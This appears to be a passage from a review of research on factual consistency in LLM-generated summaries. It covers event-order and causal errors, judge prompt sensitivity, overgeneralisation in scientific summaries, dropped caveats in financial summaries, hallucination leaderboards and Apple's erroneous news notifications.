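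Zheng and colleagues plotted DoveScore's three component scores separately and concluded that the order score helps to separate true summaries from lies, but they did not test DoveScore without it. The comparison with FActScore also supports their conclusion, although the two methods differ in how they split the text as well as in whether they score order.

The order score checks the order of events, not their causes. If a summary says that the factory closed because of the strike when the real reason was the fire, the events are still in the right order, so DoveScore can miss the error, as FActScore can. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* describes a more general way to preserve links between facts, with a graph that connects distant facts through the people, things and qualifying details they share. That method works without an external source, so it doesn't measure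 factual consistency in the sense used for summaries.

### How realistic the lies are

Zheng and colleagues accept that lies written by a language model may not resemble misinformation written by people. The lies may not resemble summarisers' mistakes either, since a summariser is unlikely to reverse 80% of the pairs of events in a story. The extreme lies, with only a few reversed pairs, are probably closest to a natural mistake, and every judge that responded to disorder did worst on them. MontageLie can't show how common such mistakes are, but in FRANK, discourse link errors of any kind were rare.

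Changing the order of events also does not always change their causes. Two scenes from separate plots of a television episode may be unrelated, and the script may not even establish which came first. The annotators checked whether each lie differed in meaning from the true summary, but not whether it implied a false cause. Most of the lies are still inconsistent with their sources, because they present the events as a chronological sequence. But a low score on MontageLie shows only that a judge fails to detect false order, and the same judge could do better or worse on false causes. The researchers did not measure how well people do on the test, so it is unclear how close to 100% a careful reader would get.

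The choice of judges also narrows the result, which does not establish the limits of current models. GPT-4o-mini was the only proprietary judge, and it had also written the lies. The largest open model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, scored 58.7%, less than the smaller Qwen3-32B.

### False order and false causes in summaries of novels

*LongNovel* (2026) provides evidence on newer models, although its summaries contain many kinds of error. The sources are passages from Chinese novels and chapters of English books, about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Half of the 600 test summaries contain errors. By the paper's counts, 156 of these 300 have planted errors, so the other 144 contain mistakes that GPT-4o and two smaller models made when summarising. Other language models identified those mistakes, and two researchers checked 204 of the test summaries.

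To plant an error, a language model rewrote a human-written summary according to one of eight prompts. Six of the prompts were for wrong entities, numbers, relationships or events, reversed meanings (such as a "not" added or removed) and invented events. The other two were for errors in the links between events:

- A temporal error reverses or scrambles the order of two or more events.
- A causal error connects unrelated events, swaps cause and effect, or gives the wrong reason for something that did happen.

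A summary could have up to three types. The judges received the whole source and the summary and rated consistency from 0 to 5, where 2 or less meant the summary was faulty. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, by source length in tokens.

| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
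| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on LongNovel | 77.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

The researchers conclude that accuracy declines with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash is a clear exception. The two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, so differences of a few points there mean little.

Temporal and causal errors tended to be the hardest to find. GPT-5.2-chat found 82.81% of the numerical errors but only 36.25% of the temporal ones, and MiniCheck-7B found none of the temporal or causal errors. An error counted as found only if the judge's explanation identified it, so GPT-5.2-chat may have rejected some summaries for a wrong number while missing the reversed events in them. Its rejection rate for summaries with temporal errors may therefore be higher than 36.25%. Its low detection rate for temporal errors fits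 Bai and colleagues' finding that general-purpose models seldom named discourse link errors correctly.

A summary can make a natural-looking error by combining correct details wrongly. In a historical novel, an emperor puts down a rebellion with 40,000 soldiers, while another 70,000 have left for a war elsewhere. The summary says the emperor sent 70,000 soldiers against the rebels. Both the number and the victory are in the source, and a version of DeepSeek-v4 gave the summary full marks.

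Splitting a summary into pieces can cause false alarms as well as hide links between the pieces. *LongNovel* also tested a method that checks each piece against a section of the novel, rechecks it against the full source if it fails, and rejects the whole summary if any piece fails both checks. At 64,000 tokens, this lowered DeepSeek-v3's accuracy from 68% to 51%. The model caught more of the faulty summaries but accepted only 16% of the correct ones, because each additional piece was another chance for a false alarm. GPT-5.2-chat, which made fewer mistakes on single pieces, improved from 81% to 83%.

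Training helped more than prompting. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 100,000 tokens from 48% to 76%, even though its training texts were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. Some of this gain may come from learning to recognise planted errors, since the researchers used the same method to plant them in the training and test sets. Without the planted examples in its training data, the model reached 71%.

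### When the judge's instructions change

All these results also depend on the prompt. Placing the summary before the novel instead of after it lowered accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 68% to 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 81% to 78% for GPT-5.2-chat.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of changing only a prompt's wording. For each judging task, they had a language model reword an existing prompt in four ways without changing its meaning. Five models then judged the same texts with all five versions. Repeated runs with an unchanged prompt agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89), but kappa fell to 0.24 across the different versions. Human annotators who received the reworded instructions still reached 0.80.

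The drop looks smaller when each model is compared only with itself. The paper's figures by task and model average 0.40, so the 0.24 probably includes disagreement between models. The drop also varies by task. The published figures by task do not include consistency ratings of summaries. The closest task is rating whether evidence supports an answer, which had the highest average kappa of any task at 0.69, with 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5.

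Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models' summaries on SummEval using differently worded prompts, and the ranking changed in 40% of the comparisons between prompt versions. In a separate test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed closely on objective tasks (Cohen's kappa of 0.82) but poorly on summarisation (0.25). The summarisation figures cover overall quality, including coherence and fluency, on which readers can reasonably differ.

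The five prompts for consistency are not fully equivalent either. One reserves the lowest score for summaries with "major" hallucinations or contradictions, while another assigns it to any summary that "contains hallucinations", so a summary with one small invention could deserve different scores under the two prompts. Only one of the five includes a reference summary for the judge. Some of the variation in ratings may therefore come from the judge correctly following different instructions. Kappa also doesn't measure how far the ratings moved, because it counts a change from 5 to 4 as a full disagreement.

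Using several prompts can make a judge more reliable. On three sets of conversations and answers, Subasic and colleagues accepted a score only if more than half of the prompts produced it. On one set, this gave a correlation with human ratings of 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. But on tasks with more than two possible scores, about 41% of cases had no majority. When they used the average for these cases instead of leaving them out, the advantage remained on one set and disappeared on the other two.

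The small differences at the top of the MontageLie table are hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues tested the whole-summary judges with only one consistency prompt. DoveScore led GPT-4o-mini by one point, and a different wording of the same instructions might reverse that.

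## Shortening by current language models: added facts and dropped qualifications

Current language models still add unsupported facts when they shorten a text, though less often than the systems of 2020, which did so in most of their one-sentence news summaries. In a 2026 test of 28 models on conversations, the source supported 91% to 96% of the statements in the summaries. Many models also state findings more broadly than the source, and most consistency checkers are not designed to detect this. Stronger compression makes models leave out more, but the evidence that it makes the remaining statements less accurate is much weaker, and few studies have varied only summary length.

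### Broader claims in summaries of scientific studies

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and general science journals such as *Nature*, and 600 were of full medical articles.

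The study looked for three kinds of broad claim in what each text said about its results:

- A generic claim is about a whole category and gives no quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A claim in the present tense suggests that a result from one sample holds in general.
- An action-guiding claim recommends something, for example that doctors should offer a therapy.

A text with at least one such claim counted as generalised, and any other text as restricted. Two specialists coded the texts. Peters and Chin-Yee report that a third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them, and that kappa for agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95.

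The table shows the share of generalised texts for 100 medical abstracts. The simple prompt contained only a request for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also contained an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | n/a |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
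| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise, but 39 is an odds ratio. LLaMA 3.3 generalised in 89% of its summaries, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times as often. Because the abstracts' rate was 20%, no model could generalise more than five times as often. The odds are 89 to 11 for LLaMA 3.3 and 20 to 80 for the abstracts, which gives a ratio of 32, or 39 after the study's statistical adjustment for other factors.

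The main measure is also narrower than a count of dropped conditions. For the four oldest models, it amounts to a count of tense changes. The study's breakdown by type for these models shows that, under every prompt, the number of summaries that generalised where the abstract had not equals the number that changed the past tense to the present (41 each for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt).

Some of these changes do little harm. One abstract concluded that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the same group. The coding can also miss a dropped condition. In the invented drug trial, the summary "The drug reduced pain" left out the age limit, but it would count as restricted because it is in the past tense. The percentages are therefore good evidence that models changed how authors framed their results,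 but only indirect evidence of how often they dropped a condition.

### How a drug trial lost its conditions

In one of the study's examples, the summary does omit the condition. An abstract about the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The patients were young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or insulin, and the drug had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes.

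The summary keeps the drug, the patients and the benefit but omits the dose, the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. A doctor who reads it could conclude that the drug works at other doses or for years, which the trial did not test. The summary also adds the word "safe", although the conclusion makes no claim about safety.

In RST terms, the model seems to have kept the nucleus and dropped the satellites. Peters and Chin-Yee did not build discourse trees or test whether the lost material was in satellites, so this is an interpretation. It also fits the example imperfectly, because the dose and the 26 weeks are short phrases inside the main clause, and most segmenters would leave them in the same discourse unit as the benefit. A tree could rank that unit as central without showing which of its words a summary has to keep.

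### Asking for accuracy

Overall, instructing models to avoid inaccuracies increased the odds of a generalised summary by a factor of 1.9. Of the models tested with both prompts, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less often when given this instruction. The paper's abstract reports that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy", but the 26% is DeepSeek's result with the simple prompt. With the accuracy prompt, the three models' rates were 60 to 73 percentage points higher than that of the abstracts.

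Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy in a prompt may make it more likely, as when people try not to think of a pink elephant. The prompt may also have led to longer answers, which give a model more chances to make a broad claim, and one such claim is enough for a text to count as generalised. They tried only one wording of the accuracy prompt, and another might have worked.

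The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words.

### Experts generalised less

For the 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors. These did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for the language models' summaries as for the specialists'. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model. University press offices, which have a reason to exaggerate, might have generalised more than the specialists did.

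The two newer models in this comparison also departed further from the full articles than from the abstracts. Relative to the source, ChatGPT-4o had an odds ratio of 24 for articles and 9 for abstracts, and DeepSeek had 41 for articles and 3 for abstracts. This is consistent with compression removing qualifications, since a full article needs far more cutting. But the articles and abstracts came from different studies, and nobody varied summary length.

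### Missing caveats and investment decisions

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether a summary leads its reader to the same decision as the full text. The texts were 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from large US companies in 2025. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to 20 bullet points, compressing the reports by a factor of about 24 and the calls by about 22.

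Two other language models then read either the original or the summary and estimated whether the share price would fall, stay about the same or rise in the next quarter. Suppose a model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after reading the original, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after reading the summary. The most probable outcome has changed from "stay" to "rise", which Lee and colleagues call a decision flip. They also measure how far the probabilities have moved:

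distance = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities)

In the example, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2.

| What the models read | Flips, reports | Flips, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original a second time | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary from an ordinary prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from a prompt that asks for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better supported of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

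The first row measures how often the models changed their answers for no reason, and the summaries caused several times as many changes. For the last row, a program got one summary from each of two models, checked the points where the summaries disagreed against passages of the source, and kept one of the two summaries unchanged.

On a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin, for example, management described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity it could not yet quantify. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside", and the model given this summary predicted a rise. A second summary kept the uncertainty and led to the same neutral prediction as the original.

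Lee and colleagues also split the sources and summaries into atomic facts and had a language model sort these into headlines, context and boilerplate. Context includes caveats, comparisons, causes and conditions. In the reports, context fell from 25% of the facts in the source to 9% in the summary. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision, 37% of the decisions returned to the original. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored 16% to 19%. The difference was smaller for the calls, where context restored 33% of the decisions and the other facts restored 19% to 27%.

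This test is a little circular, because the labelling instructions define context as facts whose removal would change how a reader interprets a headline. Still, it comes closer to measuring dropped qualifications than Peters and Chin-Yee's coding does. Many of the context facts would probably be satellites in an RST tree, but Lee and colleagues did not build trees either.

Prompting the model to include context clearly improved summaries of the reports, where the ordinary summaries had lost most of the context. On the calls, the improvement was small enough to be chance. The prompt was much more specific than "avoid inaccuracies". It instructed the model to keep the comparison that gives a number its meaning and any caveats that change the interpretation. But it also described the investment decision and instructed the model to preserve it, so the request for caveats may not explain all of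 the improvement.

In a smaller test with 150 documents, Lee and colleagues varied the summary length from 5 to 40 bullet points. The probabilities moved less with longer summaries, especially between 20 and 40 points, but flips were still much more common than when the models reread the original. All the judges were language models, and human analysts might read the summaries differently. A summary can also change the decision even when the source supports every statement in it, so a flip does not always indicate a factual inconsistency.

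### One-sentence summaries of research papers

A very short summary has room for only some parts of a study. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, examined this with 35,626 pairs of abstracts and summaries, mostly from biology and medicine. The summaries are notes of about 25 words that researchers had added to the reference lists of review articles. The abstracts average 192 words, so the compression ratio is about 7.6. Five open models summarised the same abstracts, with the length of the human note as a target.

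To find out which parts of an abstract a summary drew on, Lyu and Ke had a language model label each sentence as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. They then assigned each summary word to these roles according to how common it was in each:

probability of a role for a word = (word's frequency in that role) ÷ (sum of its frequencies in all roles)

If "mice" makes up 2 of the 40 words in the methods and 1 of the 60 words in the results, its frequencies are 0.05 and 0.017. The word then counts as 75% methods and 25% results.

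The researchers and the models both took most of their words from the results and fewest from the objective, and both moved roughly from background to conclusions. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss followed the abstract's order more closely than the others. The models reused more of the abstract's wording than the researchers did. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were new, compared with 46% for the researchers, who may also have drawn on the full paper.

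A summary made mainly from results could easily leave out details of the methods that limit those results, such as who took part. Lyu and Ke did not test this or check the summaries for factual errors. Their roles describe the function of a sentence and resemble the ones Co-opNet uses to score abstracts. A method based on single words can't detect whether a result is still stated with its condition.

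The models were also poor at keeping to the requested length. Gemma 3 averaged 29 words, but gpt-oss averaged 62 and Qwen3 153, partly because of some extremely long outputs. Researchers who compare models at a fixed length should therefore check how long the summaries are.

### Added facts on the leaderboards

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, has ranked language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. In the new version of the ranking, launched in late 2025, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles and may use only information from the article. Each summary can be at most a fifth of the article's length, a compression ratio of at least 5. Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

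At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Several larger models that reason before they answer did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were above 10%.

These rates are much higher than on the old ranking because Vectara retested many of the same models on harder material. The models had not become less accurate. The old set had only 1,000 articles, and the best models had become hard to tell apart on it. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for a processor. Hallucination rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. Vectara also changed the prompt slightly, which may have contributed to the difference.

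The rise with length could occur even if models make no more mistakes per statement. HHEM scores each summary as a whole, and a longer article allows a longer summary, with more statements that could contain an error.

The rates also depend on the detector. On AggreFact and RAGTruth, two collections with human labels, detectors of this kind, including an open version of HHEM, are less than 80% accurate. If HHEM flagged only 3.3% of a model's summaries, it can't have raised many false alarms about them, but it may have missed many errors.

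*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 Vectara paper, gives such weaknesses as the reason for a second ranking, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. The judge, FaithJudge, is a language model that is given examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

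In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's generalised the source's claims. On the FaithJudge ranking, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same rates of added facts, at 15.9% and 16.1%. The texts and tasks differed, but a model's rate of added facts is evidently a poor guide to how well it preserves the scope of a claim.

### Are human summaries more accurate?

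Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five datasets cover very long documents, science news, groups of articles, multimedia material and EU legal texts in 24 languages. Human raters, who did not know who had written each summary, ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated the human summaries as more faithful and informative, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude as slightly more coherent.

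Liu and colleagues also scored the summaries with four measures based on atomic facts, among them FActScore and VeriScore. Human summaries scored higher on all four, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. These measures assess factuality by checking each fact against outside knowledge, so a correct detail can raise the score even if it isn't in the source.

The researchers also checked the facts against the source alone. On this stricter test, the human summaries in the science news dataset scored below the average of the five models. Writers for that dataset are encouraged to explain technical terms, and they often use information from outside the paper to do so. On the other four datasets, the human summaries still scored at or above the models' average.

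The human advantage depends on the choice of human summaries. XSum's reference sentences were often unfaithful. When Liu and colleagues collected newly written summaries as a control, the human lead in faithfulness and information grew.

In their comparison, the human summaries were shorter relative to the source than the models' summaries and followed the source's order less closely. A writer who understands the text can therefore compress and reorder it heavily and still be accurate. The comparison doesn't show how the same model's accuracy would change if it had to write less.

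### Errors per summary and errors per claim

If each statement in a summary has the same chance of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, then

share of summaries with an error = 1 − (1 − error rate per statement) ^ (number of statements)

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, provide realistic numbers for this formula. They had 28 models each summarise 1,800 conversations, then split the 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million atomic facts, about 22 per summary. The source supported 96.4% of the facts from GPT-5, the best model, and 91.0% of those from GLM-Z1-9B, the worst, leaving 3.6% and 9.0% unsupported.

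| Statements in the summary | At least one error, 3.6% per statement | At least one error, 9.0% per statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 38% |
| 10 | 31% | 61% |
| 22 | 55% | 87% |
| 40 | 77% | 98% |

So a model with 96% of its facts supported could still make a mistake in more than half of its summaries. The true share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in the same summaries. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a balanced accuracy of 87% on 2,625 facts that people had labelled, so some of the "unsupported" facts may be correct.

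The conversations in the same study vary greatly in length, so the results by type of conversation, shown in the next table, give a hint about compression. "Key facts" are the points a summary should contain, which a language model selected with help from human experts.

| Conversation | Average tokens | GPT-5, facts supported | GPT-4o, facts supported | GPT-4o, key facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
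| Daily life | 215 | 93.1% | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| Customer service | 266 | 95.8% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 73.7% |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 50.4% |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 36.5% |
| Film and TV scripts | 12,868 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 42.5% |

The shortest conversations had the highest rate of unsupported facts, and the meetings, which presumably needed far more cutting, had the lowest. GPT-4o instead left out more as the conversations grew longer. It included about three quarters of the key facts from everyday chats but little more than a third from meetings. Small models were less robust. GLM-Z1-9B, for example, did worst on the scripts, where the source supported only 85.7% of its facts.

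Other differences between the conversations may explain part of this. Friends who chat leave much unsaid, which can lead a summariser to fill the gaps, while people in meetings tend to spell things out. Checking atomic facts separately can also miss dropped conditions and false links between facts, the errors that compression is likely to cause.

Models that reason before answering included more key facts but were no more faithful. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B included 68.9% of the key facts, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary version, but the share of supported facts fell from 95.3% to 93.9%. Several reasoning models also have high hallucination rates on Vectara's ranking.

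### Varying the length directly

A more direct way to study compression is to have a model summarise the same text at several lengths. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) did this with passages of about 5,000 tokens in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*. They borrowed from rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory about how much a message can shrink for a given loss. The rate is the number of words in the summary, and the distortion is the share of questions about the passage that a language model can't answer correctly from the summary.

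Gong and colleagues also define an ideal curve, which shows the fewest words needed to answer a given number of questions. Each question has a statement that answers it, and the shortest statements come first. With statements of 8, 12 and 20 words, answering one question takes 8 words, two take 20 and three take 40. A statement with several conditions comes late on this curve because it is longer. To allow for importance, the researchers therefore arranged the questions in levels from the main ideas down to details. RST inspired this hierarchy, but a language model built it, and it contains no named relations.

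For the larger models, longer summaries generally supported more correct answers. Below 300 words, the small models GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as the larger ones, but they gained little from extra length beyond 500. At some lengths, GPT-4.1-mini's longer summaries led to more wrong answers than its shorter ones. Gong and colleagues suggest contradictions or hallucinations in the longer summaries as one possible cause, but they didn't check for either. GPT-4.1-mini also had trouble reaching the longer lengths requested.

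The curves measure loss of information, not factual consistency, because a wrong answer can result from an omission as well as from a false statement. They support the expectation that shorter summaries leave out more, but they don't show that either shortening or lengthening a summary raises the error rate per claim.

### Apple's news notifications

A single error can matter a great deal when people read only the summary. In December 2024, an Apple feature that condensed phone notifications produced a false headline under the BBC's name. It said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself, an event the feature had invented. The BBC complained to Apple. It also reported on a screenshot of a *New York Times* notification that the feature had shortened to "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued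 a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.
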